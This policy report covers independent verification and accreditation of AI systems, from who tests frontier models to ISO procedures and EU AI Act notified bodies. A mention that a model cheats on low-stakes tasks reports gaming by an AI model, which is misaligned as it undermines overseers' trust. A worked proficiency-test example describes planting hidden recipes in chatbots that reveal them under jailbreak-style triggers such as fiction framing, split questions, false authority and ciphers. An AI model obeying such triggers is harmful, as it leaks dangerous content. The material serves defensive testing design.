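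The figures need some caution. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train models on them, which also prevents outsiders from repeating the tests. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays the argument that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. That is plausible, but the benchmark measures only ordinary tasks.

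Gray Swan also has commercial interests in the industry it ranks. It sells AI security products, and Zico Kolter, one of its founders, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Nothing suggests that this affected any score, and the company publishes an independence policy. But a reader who sees an OpenAI model at the top of the table would want somebody else to confirm the result, which is difficult because the test items are private.

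A second tester with its own methods can help. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the company's "Hard" hacking challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither model solved any at the top level. Irregular and AISI agree that GPT-6 Astra is much better at hacking than its predecessor, but the apparent size of the improvement depends heavily on who designed the test. AISI's test shows a jump from complete failure to complete success, while Irregular's shows a smaller rise.

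### Outsiders without the developer's consent

Academics and journalists can examine a system without asking anyone's permission. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' commercial software for guessing a person's sex from a photograph. Error rates were as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions, whose error rates for darker-skinned women were 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower. Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not named, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for this group. The comparison is small and the companies differed in other ways, but it suggests that public criticism helped, mainly at the companies that were named.

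This approach fails when the answer is in a company's internal records, as Wright and colleagues found in New York. Outsiders also risk a lawsuit if they break a website's terms of use, for example by submitting fictitious job applications, and a developer can close their accounts.

### Public, private or adversarial verification

Supporters of state testing think a public body should examine the most dangerous systems itself. In 2025 the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers to put advanced models through a testing programme at the Department of Energy. A state tester can use classified knowledge about weapons and does not depend on clients for income.

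Governments are not neutral about AI. In July 2025 Britain signed a partnership with OpenAI that covered possible investment in data centres as well as research with AISI. A month earlier the US government had renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and added guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation to its duties. A law could help separate state testers from these interests by guaranteeing their budgets and requiring them to publish, as laws do for some accident investigators. AISI lacks that separation and works inside a department that also promotes the industry.

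In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose a market in which governments decide which outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete on cost and method. Fathom, a US non-profit, campaigns for a related system of independent verification organisations. Both proposals respond to the difficulty governments have in hiring AI experts and updating technical rules quickly.

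Developers may choose whichever verifier is easiest to satisfy. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. Hadfield and Clark propose that the government monitor results and withdraw the licences of private regulators that fall short.

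This answer works better for common harms than for rare ones. Each year, a government could compare the selection rates of hiring tools checked by two verifiers. But suppose a lax verifier's clients would cause a catastrophe once in 50 years on average, and a strict verifier's clients once in 100. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 82% under the lax verifier and 90% under the strict one, so a decade without one would barely help the government tell them apart. For frontier models, the government would have to judge the verifiers' methods directly, which requires much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

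The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI, wants a profession of supervised private auditors, as Brundage and colleagues propose in *Frontier AI Auditing*. AVERI does not plan to conduct audits itself.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse", because companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An auditor who declared a model safe in this respect would be offering a private opinion. AVERI's supporters can point out that accountants audited companies for decades before the profession had common written standards, and that this practice helped to produce those standards. Auditors can also start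 with promises that can already be checked, such as a developer's promise to run a named test before release. Cotra's objection seems right about a general certificate of safety, but it leaves room for narrower audits, particularly if the auditors publish their evidence.

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) place more weight on people the developer did not hire. They compare audit systems in finance, health and environmental protection, and conclude that audits alone are unlikely to hold developers to account. Outsiders need legal protection, access, a way to learn about harmful incidents, and a way to make companies respond to the findings. Their main advantage is that they can investigate questions the developer would not pay anyone to examine.

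Critics of this approach have good reason to doubt that strangers should get access to a frontier model with its safeguards off, since an attacker could pose as a researcher. But without such access, outsiders cannot test a model that a company uses only internally. Raji and colleagues' proposals allow for official approval of auditors, and the EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms to give vetted researchers access to some data. A similar rule could work well for hiring tools, but vetting for the most dangerous models would probably have to be so strict that few outsiders would pass.

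### Matching the verifier to the system

These positions conflict less when the choice is about a particular claim. Whoever is choosing can list the evidence that might disprove the claim and rule out every verifier who could not obtain or understand it. The best of the rest is the one with the least to lose from publishing a bad result. If none remain, the claim needs two verifiers, or a law that gives one verifier the missing access.

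To check whether an employer's hiring tool selects women much less often than men, a verifier needs the employer's applicant records and fairly simple statistics. A commercial auditor can do this, and there are too many employers for a government to check them all. But the employer may hide a bad result, so a regulator should be able to demand the records and repeat the calculation. Suppose 3,000 employers in a city use such tools and the regulator can repeat 60 audits a year. If the regulator chose employers at random, it would recheck each one about once every 50 years, so it should also target employers that attract complaints or publish audits with a lot of missing data. Academics could submit pairs of résumés that differ only in a gap in employment, a test that neither auditors nor regulators are likely to run. The law would need to protect academics who do this.

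For a medical device that reports on X-rays without a doctor, the claim to be verified concerns missed disease, so the verifier needs clinical expertise as well as the developer's files. A product-safety certifier with medical staff is the natural choice before sale. After that, hospitals should test the software on their own patients. Wong, Otles and colleagues did this at the University of Michigan's hospital for a tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). The tool missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. The developer had reported considerably better figures. A medical regulator can restrict or withdraw a device that does badly in use.

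No single verifier is enough for a frontier model. A government institute is best placed to test whether the model can help with weapons or break into networks, because it can use state secrets and is less likely than a private company to leak dangerous details. To check how the developer trains, guards and uses its models internally, a specialist non-profit or an audit firm needs long-term access to records and staff, and someone other than the developer should choose it. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, which few non-profits could manage alone. Commercial testers and unaffiliated researchers can test the public version and repeat their tests after every update.

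The AI Evaluator Forum wants developers to let evaluators disagree in public, and the difference between AISI's and Irregular's results shows why that would be useful. But if a developer refuses to let anyone examine a model it uses internally, only a regulator with compulsory powers could overrule the refusal. Other verifiers could only report it.

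## Accrediting a verifier step by step

Few people who rely on a verifier can judge its work themselves. A town that sends its drinking water to an outside laboratory has the same problem, so an accreditation body judges the laboratory for the town. ISO/IEC 17011 (ISO, 2017), the international standard for accreditation bodies, sets out the procedure. This procedure is much the same for laboratories that test water and firms that certify fire doors, and several countries now apply it to AI.

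### From application to renewal

To apply, the laboratory describes its owners, staff, equipment and sites, and proposes a scope of accreditation. The scope must identify at least what the laboratory tests, which characteristic it measures and what type of test it uses. "Lead in drinking water, by mass spectrometry" is specific enough, while "water quality" is too broad. A laboratory accredited only for lead is not accredited for arsenic, even if it measures both with the same machine.

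The accreditation body must then check whether it has people who can judge this particular work. It appoints a team under a lead assessor. The team may include technical experts, who supply specialist knowledge but do not assess on their own. The laboratory learns the team members' names in advance and may object, for example to an expert who works for a competitor.

The team first reads the laboratory's procedures, and the accreditation body can stop there if the procedures are bad enough. Otherwise the assessors usually visit the office, where they interview staff and trace finished reports back to the raw records. They also watch the staff carry out a test within the scope, which is called witnessing. An accreditation body that skips witnessing must justify why. If the work takes place at a client's site, the verifier's contract must oblige the client to let the assessors in.

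In a proficiency test, the laboratory measures a sample whose lead content the organiser already knows. ISO/IEC 17011 lists such results among the evidence assessors can use, and the separate standard for laboratories requires each laboratory to compare its results with those of other laboratories where a suitable comparison exists. The accreditation body should not run the test itself, since it may not sell the services it accredits.

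The laboratory receives a written list of its failings and must explain their causes and correct them by a deadline. Assessors may point out possible improvements but may not recommend particular solutions, because they would later be judging their own advice. People who took no part in the assessment then decide whether to accredit the laboratory. At DAkkS, the German accreditation body, a committee does this. A rejected applicant can appeal, but at ANAB, an American accreditation body, appeals can only consider whether ANAB followed its procedures (*MS Accreditation Manual*, 2022).

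The accreditation body must fully reassess a laboratory at least every five years and check a sample of its accredited scope at least every two years. It can also make an extra visit after a complaint or a change of key staff. If the laboratory falls short, the accreditation body can suspend its accreditation, cancel part of the scope or withdraw the accreditation. It must begin withdrawal if there is evidence of fraud, and it must publish suspensions and withdrawals.

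### Who checks the accreditation bodies

Accreditation bodies generally get their authority from governments. In a peer evaluation, staff from several accreditation bodies visit another one and assess it against ISO/IEC 17011. Regional groups organise most of these visits. The Asia-Pacific group, APAC (2026), had 222 evaluators and technical experts in September 2025. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) is the international body above the regional groups. It replaced two older international organisations on 1 January 2026.

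Accreditation bodies that pass can join a mutual recognition arrangement. The Swiss Accreditation Service's *The accreditation network* explains that South Korea or the United States can then accept a Swiss test report without further testing. IAF, one of the two older organisations, says in its *MLA Member List* (2025) that under this recognition certificates are "equally reliable" if the certifiers meet the same standard, and "equivalent" if the certified products or organisations do too.

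Neither phrase means that the standard is good. Peer evaluators can confirm that an accreditation body chose its assessors properly and watched the right number of tests. But if no laboratory has a sound method for detecting some dangerous ability in a model, peer evaluation will not reveal this, because every accreditation body will be relying on the same weak methods.

### Matching the standard to the work

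ISO/IEC 17011 governs the accreditation body. The verifier has to meet a different standard, depending on what it does.

| Standard for the verifier | Kind of work | Possible AI example | What the work leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing | Measuring how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice | Whether that rate is acceptable |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection | Examining a face-recognition gate as installed at an airport | How the developer manages later updates |
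| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifying products, processes and services | Certifying that one version of a hiring tool meets a published set of criteria | Other versions of the tool |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifying management systems | Certifying how a company manages its AI work | How any particular model behaves |
| ISO/IEC 17029 | Validating and verifying claims | Confirming that a developer ran a named test before release, as it said | Anything the developer did not claim |

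A verifier with the wrong accreditation may not have shown the competence its work requires. Jacobs and colleagues point out that a body accredited only under ISO/IEC 17021-1 has not shown that it can assess technical systems, and an inspection body has not shown that it can assess a developer's quality management. ISO/IEC 17065 covers both kinds of competence, and Europe's accreditation bodies prefer it for notified bodies that assess biometric systems under the AI Act.

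The inspection standard is already used in a field close to AI. Firms that assess the cybersecurity of US defence contractors must meet it, according to ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 and ISO/IEC 17024:2026 Now Available* (2026). ISO/IEC 17029 seems well suited to checking whether frontier developers keep the promises in their safety frameworks, but few verifiers are available. APAC counts 72,903 accredited laboratories and only 449 validation and verification bodies, and the specialised scopes it lists for validation and verification mostly concern greenhouse gases.

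### ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006

Most accredited AI work so far concerns management systems. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard to which Workday is certified, a company decides which of its AI activities the management system covers, assesses their risks, assigns responsibilities and chooses its controls. If it leaves out any control in the standard's annex, it must explain why. The certifier reads the company's records, interviews staff and checks that the company does what its documents describe.

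ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1 for certifiers that audit AI management systems (IEC, 2025). One clause forbids them to advise their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management, according to the *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS* used by India's accreditation body (NABCB, 2026). A firm that serves as a developer's outside data protection officer therefore cannot also certify that developer's AI management system.

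ISO/IEC 42001 sets criteria for a company's processes, so a certificate gives little information about any one model. Suppose two companies sell customer-service chatbots. Both require a safety test before each release, record the result and have a manager sign it. The first company sends its chatbot 2,000 hostile messages and cancels the release after two bad answers. The second sends 20 polite questions and tolerates five bad answers. A good certifier might object that the second test does not match the risks the company identified, but the standard sets no minimum number of messages and no limit on bad answers. The two companies could easily receive identical certificates.

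*Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) describes a pilot by Canada's accreditation body that assessed organisations under ISO/IEC 17021-1 and AI-enabled products in line with ISO/IEC 17065. A key lesson was that ISO/IEC 42001 is "intentionally general". For higher-risk uses, the accreditation body recommends adding an industry scheme with testable criteria and sampling rules, like those already used in forestry and food safety.

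The case for certifying the organisation anyway is that AI systems keep changing, and Jacobs and colleagues argue that a developer's response matters a great deal when its system starts to behave differently. A certified developer should also have a list of its AI systems and records of changes to them, which a tester needs in order to know what it has tested.

### What does not carry over to AI

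A water laboratory checks its measurements with a reference material, such as a solution whose lead content a specialist producer has certified. APAC counts 300 accredited producers of such materials. No producer sells a chatbot with a certified rate of dangerous answers, and the rate would be hard to define because it depends on who asks and how hard they try. Without such a reference, a laboratory that sends a chatbot 1,000 hostile messages and gets no dangerous answers cannot tell from that result whether the chatbot is safe or the messages were badly written.

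Laboratories that measure lead also follow published methods, but methods for testing generative AI are unsettled. Singapore proposed an international standard for benchmarking and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) only in April 2026, as W.Media's *Singapore proposes new AI testing standard* (2026) reports. Until testers agree on a method, an accreditation body can confirm that a laboratory applies its own method consistently, but it has little basis for saying the method works.

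Scopes also go out of date. Two years between checks is reasonable for lead testing, but a laboratory that learned to test chatbots two years ago may now receive agents that browse the web and place orders. ISO/IEC 17011 allows a flexible scope, under which a verifier may change its methods without fresh approval as long as it stays within its confirmed competence. A flexible scope seems almost unavoidable for AI, but the laboratory must then recognise where its competence ends, and it may sincerely regard an agent as a chatbot with a few extra features.

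The shortage of assessors may be the most serious problem. People who can tell a skilled chatbot tester from a poor one mostly work for developers or for the verifiers themselves, and countries cannot easily find enough assessors among their own staff. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries from public information and found that most were relatively well prepared in institutions but weaker in technical evaluation and verification. An accreditation body that cannot find an expert should turn the application down. It may be tempted to assess the paperwork instead, which its staff already know how to do, and accredit a laboratory because its records are tidy, without knowing whether its testers are skilled.

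### Accrediting a laboratory that tests for dangerous chemical advice

Suppose a ten-person laboratory wants accreditation to test chatbots for dangerous chemical advice. The numbers in this example are illustrative. The laboratory proposes to test, in English and through the interface that customers use, whether text chatbots give usable instructions for making any of 30 listed toxic chemicals. It chooses this narrow scope because "AI safety testing" would be far too broad for anyone to assess. Its method is 1,500 fixed questions, followed by 40 hours of improvised attack by two specialists. The scope excludes images, biological weapons, models that outsiders have retrained, and agents that can order chemicals.

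The accreditation body has an experienced laboratory assessor but nobody who knows the subject. It recruits a chemist from a government defence laboratory and a security researcher whose job is to find ways to make chatbots misbehave. The applicant objects to the researcher because the researcher is seeking a job with one of its rivals, so the accreditation body finds somebody else.

In the document review, the team finds that the grading guide counts an answer as dangerous if it is "helpful" but does not define the word. The laboratory writes a definition that two chemists can apply separately before comparing their grades.

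At the office, the assessors choose three finished reports and trace every figure to the stored conversations. They also ask two graders to re-mark 100 old answers without seeing the earlier marks. The graders disagree on 18, mostly answers that sound expert but contain an error that would ruin the result. The laboratory concludes that one grader lacks the chemistry and reassigns that person. The assessors also check who can open the stored conversations, because the successful attacks recorded in them are dangerous.

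Finally, the team watches the laboratory test a client's chatbot. The client had to agree to this observation in its contract, and a developer that fears leaks may well refuse such a clause. The security expert notices a weakness that the written procedures could not have revealed. Both attackers abandon a line of questioning after the chatbot's first refusal, although persistence often works.

### A proficiency test with planted faults

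An assessor who witnesses one test can see how the laboratory works, but not how often it misses faults. To measure the miss rate, an independent organiser needs to have the laboratory test chatbots whose faults the organiser already knows. Researchers have run comparable exercises using models with deliberately planted hidden objectives.

The organiser starts by making 40 chatbots from a model that anyone can download. It invents a compound with an eight-step recipe that exists nowhere else, and trains 20 of the chatbots on the recipe. Each of these refuses to reveal it except under one condition. Five reveal it to a user who asks for a scene in a novel, five to a user who spreads the question over several messages, five to a user who claims to be a safety inspector, and five to a user who writes in a simple cipher. The other 20 chatbots have never seen the recipe, but ten of them confidently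 make up a wrong one.

The laboratory has ten working days. It receives the recipe so that it can grade answers, and an answer counts as dangerous if it gives at least six of the eight steps correctly. The laboratory does not know how many chatbots are faulty.

Because the compound is invented, nobody has to produce real instructions for a poison, and the organiser can be sure which chatbots are clean. With a real poison, a tester might find a genuine fault that the organiser had overlooked, and lose marks for it.

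A laboratory misses a fault if it submits no conversation that the organiser can repeat to get the recipe from a faulty chatbot. It raises a false alarm if it reports a clean chatbot as dangerous. To pass, a laboratory may have at most two missed faults and two false alarms. Three laboratories might score as follows.

| Laboratory | Missed faults (of 20) | False alarms (of 20) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
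| A | 1 | 2 | Pass |
| B | 0 | 9 | Fail |
| C | 5 | 1 | Fail |

Laboratory B found every fault, but it also accepted most of the made-up recipes as real. False alarms matter because most chatbots that clients bring may be clean. If 10 of 200 chatbots are faulty, a tester that misses 10% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones will flag 9 faulty chatbots and 19 clean ones. About two-thirds of its alarms would be false, and developers would soon learn to ignore them.

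Laboratory C missed all five chatbots that reveal the recipe over several messages and found everything else. The accreditation body could offer it a narrower scope, limited to single-message attacks. This would accurately reflect what the laboratory can detect, but it would not be very useful to a client whose customers send several messages in a conversation.

Twenty faults are too few for a reliable result. A laboratory that misses 5% of faults in the long run would meet the limit on missed faults about 92% of the time. One that misses 20% would still meet it about 21% of the time, and with three attempts it would have about a 50% chance of meeting it at least once. With 60 faults and a limit of six, the better laboratory would meet the limit about 97% of the time and the worse one about 3%. The organiser should therefore plant more faults if it can afford to, limit retakes, and publish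 how many attempts each laboratory needed.

Adding more chatbots would not remove the test's other limits. It measures how well a laboratory searches and grades against a known recipe, but not whether its staff know any chemistry, so the defence chemist would have to examine the staff separately. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. A laboratory that knows it is taking a test can assign its best people, so the Houston Forensic Science Center mixes disguised test cases into its analysts' ordinary work. An organiser could do the same by posing as a small company with a chatbot to sell.

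If the laboratory passes, the accreditation body might accredit it for two years instead of the maximum five and test it on a new set of planted faults every six months. The body could suspend the accreditation if the laboratory fails a test or its only chemist leaves.

### Which bodies accredit AI work

At least eight national or regional accreditation bodies now accredit certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 or have opened a programme to do so. The British, American and Dutch bodies have all accredited BSI (2026), a large British certifier. Sartoretto reports that the Canadian body has accredited MHM Advisory, initially against a draft of ISO/IEC 42006. The joint body for Australia and New Zealand has accredited Intertek (2025), and Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* describes accreditation by Italy's Accredia. Singapore opened its programme in February 2025, according to the Singapore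 Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025). India's NABCB (2026) has published criteria for applicants.

All of this accreditation is for judging how organisations manage AI. Accreditation for testing how AI systems behave is much rarer. The main example is the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* in Singapore, which accredits firms to test AI systems for safety and reliability within a defined scope. The foundation belongs to a government agency and is separate from the country's general accreditation body.

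Verifiers are moving towards checking products too. In October 2026, BSI launched schemes for high-risk biometrics, language model performance and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). BSI's three accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001 do not necessarily cover this work. Under ISO/IEC 17011, a verifier may claim accreditation only for the activities in its scope, which clients can look up on the accreditation body's register.

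### Accrediting firms and certifying people

Individuals can also earn credentials, and the bodies that certify them may be accredited under another standard, ISO/IEC 17024. ANAB has accredited one such body, TRECCERT, to certify lead auditors and lead implementers of ISO/IEC 42001. For testers, *ISTQB® Certified Tester Foundation Level*, from BCS, the British professional body for computing, describes an AI testing certificate that requires an earlier certificate in software testing. Because BCS also recommends the AI certificate to project managers and business analysts who want a basic understanding of the subject, it is weak evidence that someone can break a chatbot's safeguards.

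An accredited firm has to show that it controls its contracts, its stored data and the final wording of its reports, which no employee controls alone. Even if a tester does excellent work, the firm's director can soften the conclusions. But a firm's skill may depend on two or three people who could resign at any time, so accredited verifiers must report changes in key staff without delay.

Personal certificates are cheaper, and they suit academics and small non-profits that cannot afford full accreditation. They also make it harder to escape a bad record, because a tester who loses a certificate for faking results loses it at every employer, while a firm that loses its accreditation can reopen under another name with the same staff. Brundage and colleagues propose a tiered accreditation programme for frontier auditors, with endorsements for particular specialities. Such a programme could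 require an accredited firm to name a certified specialist for each part of its scope, and to stop that part of the work when the specialist leaves.

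## Official approval of verifiers in the European Union, Britain and Asia

A government must decide separately whether an accredited verifier's certificates have legal force. The European Union has the most elaborate procedure for this, but many developers of high-risk AI will never need a verifier that has completed it.

### Which systems need a notified body

Article 43 of the AI Act assigns a procedure to each kind of high-risk system based on what the system is for, who will use it, and whether another product law already applies.

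| System | Who assesses it before sale | When the AI Act's high-risk duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Tool that screens job applicants | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
| Face recognition for a stadium, harmonised standards fully applied | The developer or a notified body, as the developer prefers | 2 December 2027 |
| The same software, standards missing or only partly applied | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
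| The same software for police or border guards | A public supervisory authority, which takes the notified body's place | 2 December 2027 |
| Diagnostic software that medical-device law already sends to a notified body | A notified body, under both laws at once | 2 August 2028 |
| Software that counts as a low-risk medical device | The manufacturer, under medical-device law | Never, unless the use is on the Act's separate high-risk list |

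Developers of AI for hiring, education, credit scoring and critical infrastructure assess their own systems. According to the Act's preamble, lawmakers limited the role of outside certifiers "at least in an initial phase" because certifiers have more experience with product safety than with the risks these systems pose. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to these systems without a new act of parliament.

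Under the 2026 amendment, systems already on the market when the duties start are also exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A stadium could buy face-recognition software in November 2027 and use it for years without any notified body having assessed it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

### Self-assessment and outside assessment

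Annex VI of the Act describes self-assessment, which the law calls internal control. The developer checks that its quality management system meets the Act and compares the technical documentation with the legal requirements. It also confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. Nobody outside the company has to read any of this before the system goes on sale.

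Annex VII describes assessment by a notified body. For example, a company might sell software that recognises banned supporters at a football ground. If it has not fully applied the standards, it may choose any notified body in the EU that is designated for such systems. The notified body audits how the company designs and tests its software, manages data and responds to problems after sale. It then examines the software's documentation. If the company's own tests are unconvincing, the notified body must run tests itself. It also has the right to see data and models under certain conditions. If the software fails because of its training data, the company must retrain it before applying again.

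A certificate for a biometric system lasts at most four years. During that time, the notified body audits the company periodically and may test the software again. Jacobs and colleagues consider this surveillance very important, and Annex VI has no equivalent. If the stadium installed new cameras, for example, the software might start to confuse innocent supporters with banned ones. An auditor might discover this from the company's complaint records, whereas a check before the first sale could not detect it.

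### How product laws change the answer

AI in a physical product is high-risk only if a listed product law already requires a third party to assess the product and the AI either is the product itself or performs a safety function in it. The European Union's amendment narrowed the definition of a safety function. Software that stops lift doors from closing on a passenger qualifies because its failure could injure someone, but software that sends lifts to busy floors to shorten waiting times does not, because it serves only convenience.

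This arrangement spares manufacturers two separate assessments, but it makes the AI Act depend on risk categories that lawmakers mostly drew up without AI in mind. Jacobs and colleagues object that adding AI can make a product riskier without moving it into a higher category. Their most troubling example is custom-made medical devices. Software made for a particular patient is in the highest risk class if it informs treatment decisions where a mistake could be fatal. But medical-device law requires outside assessment of a custom-made device in that class only if it is implantable, so the software needs no assessment by a notified body and is not subject to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Medical-device law protects patients in other ways, but Jacobs and colleagues think lawmakers probably never intended this gap.

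Product laws also differ in what they require of a notified body. Many combine standard procedures called modules. In Module B the body examines a product's design, and in Module C the manufacturer itself ensures that production matches that design, so no outside body has to audit its quality management. In Module H the body approves the quality management system but does not necessarily examine each product's design. Annex VII closely resembles H1, a stricter variant of Module H in which the body does both.

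The module determines what a verifier must prove about itself. Europe's accreditation bodies prefer ISO/IEC 17065 for Annex VII. For Module H, they often choose the management-system standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, but also require auditors to be able to make professional judgements about the product. Jacobs and colleagues compared the modules in all the listed product laws and concluded that these competence requirements suit AI fairly well. They found the procedures weaker, because a capable verifier might never have to use half of its skills.

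The original AI Act required notified bodies for products to check the AI system's documentation, but did not add an audit of quality management where the product law lacked one. In 2025 the Commission proposed to add the audit and delete the separate check of the system. Jacobs and colleagues warned that a verifier using Module H might then never examine the AI itself. The final amendment requires both the audit and the check of the system, along with continued surveillance. A verifier that has only examined designs will presumably need to hire people who can audit a company's quality management.

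Other parts of the amendment could reduce what verifiers check. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where a product law already gives equal or better protection, so that manufacturers can skip the matching AI Act requirement. The amendment also removes machinery from this system. The Commission will instead write AI requirements into the machinery law, due to apply by 2 August 2028.

The amendment kept medical devices directly under the AI Act, but lawmakers are also revising medical-device law. In September 2026, TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warned that this revision could take devices out of the Act. TÜV-Verband has an interest in keeping conformity assessments because it represents German inspection companies that earn money from them.

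### How a verifier becomes a notified body

A verifier applies to the notifying authority of the country where it is established, which is the public body that assesses, designates and monitors verifiers. Countries may leave the assessment and monitoring to their national accreditation body. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks how countries carry out the Act, Hungary went further and made its accreditation authority the notifying authority, and Finland has four notifying authorities for different kinds of system.

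The applicant must say which kinds of AI it wants to assess, using a list of codes that the 2026 amendment added. Some codes identify a use, such as emotion recognition, and others identify a technology, such as machine learning on images, generative AI, or emerging techniques including agents. The codes limit a designation in the same way that a scope limits an accreditation. An applicant with experts in face images must therefore show that it understands agents before it can add them later.

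Applicants usually prove their competence through accreditation, but it is not compulsory. Under Article 29 (Springlex, 2024), an applicant without an accreditation certificate must give the authority all the documents it needs to verify and monitor compliance. The amendment also lets verifiers already designated under another product law reuse their documents, and they can make a single application under both laws if the other law provides for it.

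Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the developer, the developer's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body and its responsible staff must not help to design, market or use the systems it assesses, or sell consultancy that would compromise its judgement. It needs permanent access to people who understand the relevant type of AI, its data and the legal requirements. It may subcontract some work, but it must have enough in-house expertise to judge the subcontractor's work. It also needs suitable cybersecurity, confidentiality rules and, normally, liability insurance.

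If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the verifier is accredited, or two months if it relied on other evidence. The verifier may start work only if nobody objects in that time. If anyone does, the Commission consults the country and the verifier, then decides whether the designation is justified.

The notifying authority can later restrict, suspend or withdraw a notified body's designation. The Commission must investigate whenever there is reason to doubt a body's competence, and it can withdraw the designation itself if the country then fails to act. This oversight matters because a developer can choose a notified body in any member state, so one lenient authority could affect the whole EU market.

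### Designations by late 2026

EU countries were supposed to appoint their notifying authorities by 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, only nine of the 27 had appointed both a notifying authority and the market surveillance authority that polices products on sale by 17 June 2026. Another 12 had draft laws, announcements or one of the two authorities, and six had appointed neither. Germany and France were among those that had only draft laws.

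Some verifiers obtained accreditation before there was an authority they could apply to for notification. DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced on 10 March that it was the first certification body accredited under the Act for biometric systems, covering remote identification, emotion recognition and sorting people into categories. Two weeks later, BSI (2026) announced a "temporary accreditation" for the same three uses. Both accreditations came from the Dutch accreditation council, and neither company mentioned a notification. In June the Netherlands still had only a draft law to appoint its notifying authorities.

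DEKRA also described itself as "authorized to conduct conformity assessment" of such systems. Accreditation alone does not authorise this under the AI Act, because the verifier must also be notified. Confusion between accreditation and notification may explain why published counts of notified bodies conflict. The only count that matters legally is in the European Commission's database. The Commission's *Article 35* page says it must publish every notified body's number and the activities it may carry out. A developer should look for its verifier in the database before paying for a certificate, since the two accreditation announcements do not establish that either company could issue a valid one.

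The amendment temporarily allows notified bodies for medical devices, lifts and other listed products to assess the AI requirements without a new designation, if an authority has already checked their independence and expertise against parts of Article 31. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. But the amendment's preamble describes this power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would expire about six months before the duties for products begin in August 2028. A medical-device verifier whose application is still pending at that point might be unable to issue the certificates its clients need.

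Team-NB, the association of medical-device notified bodies, complained that legislators had done little for almost two years to enable designations. Its members would benefit from faster designation, but the Future of Life Institute's figures support the complaint. The postponement will help only if countries now appoint their authorities quickly, because assessing applicants and then their clients' systems also takes time.

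### General-purpose models

Notified bodies have no role in checking general-purpose models as such. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models, those that pose "systemic risk", to evaluate their own models. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, offers developers one way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

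Developers that sign the safety chapter agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their models, in addition to running their own tests. These evaluators should have expertise in the relevant risk, experience of testing models and adequate security. No authority approves them. The developer decides who qualifies and appoints them, though the Commission can later scrutinise the choice.

The code lets a developer skip external evaluation if it can show that the new model is at least as safe as a suitable earlier one. A developer may also skip it if it searched in good time, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and found no qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This second exception is understandable while good evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help the supply grow. An accreditation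 scheme would at least let the Commission check a developer's claim that nobody was suitable against a list of available verifiers.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may evaluate a model when a developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance. It may also investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

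With these powers, the AI Office could act as a verifier of last resort, but it does not have to test every model before release. In November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). A company's answers are much weaker evidence than a test of its model, though they may help the office decide what to test.

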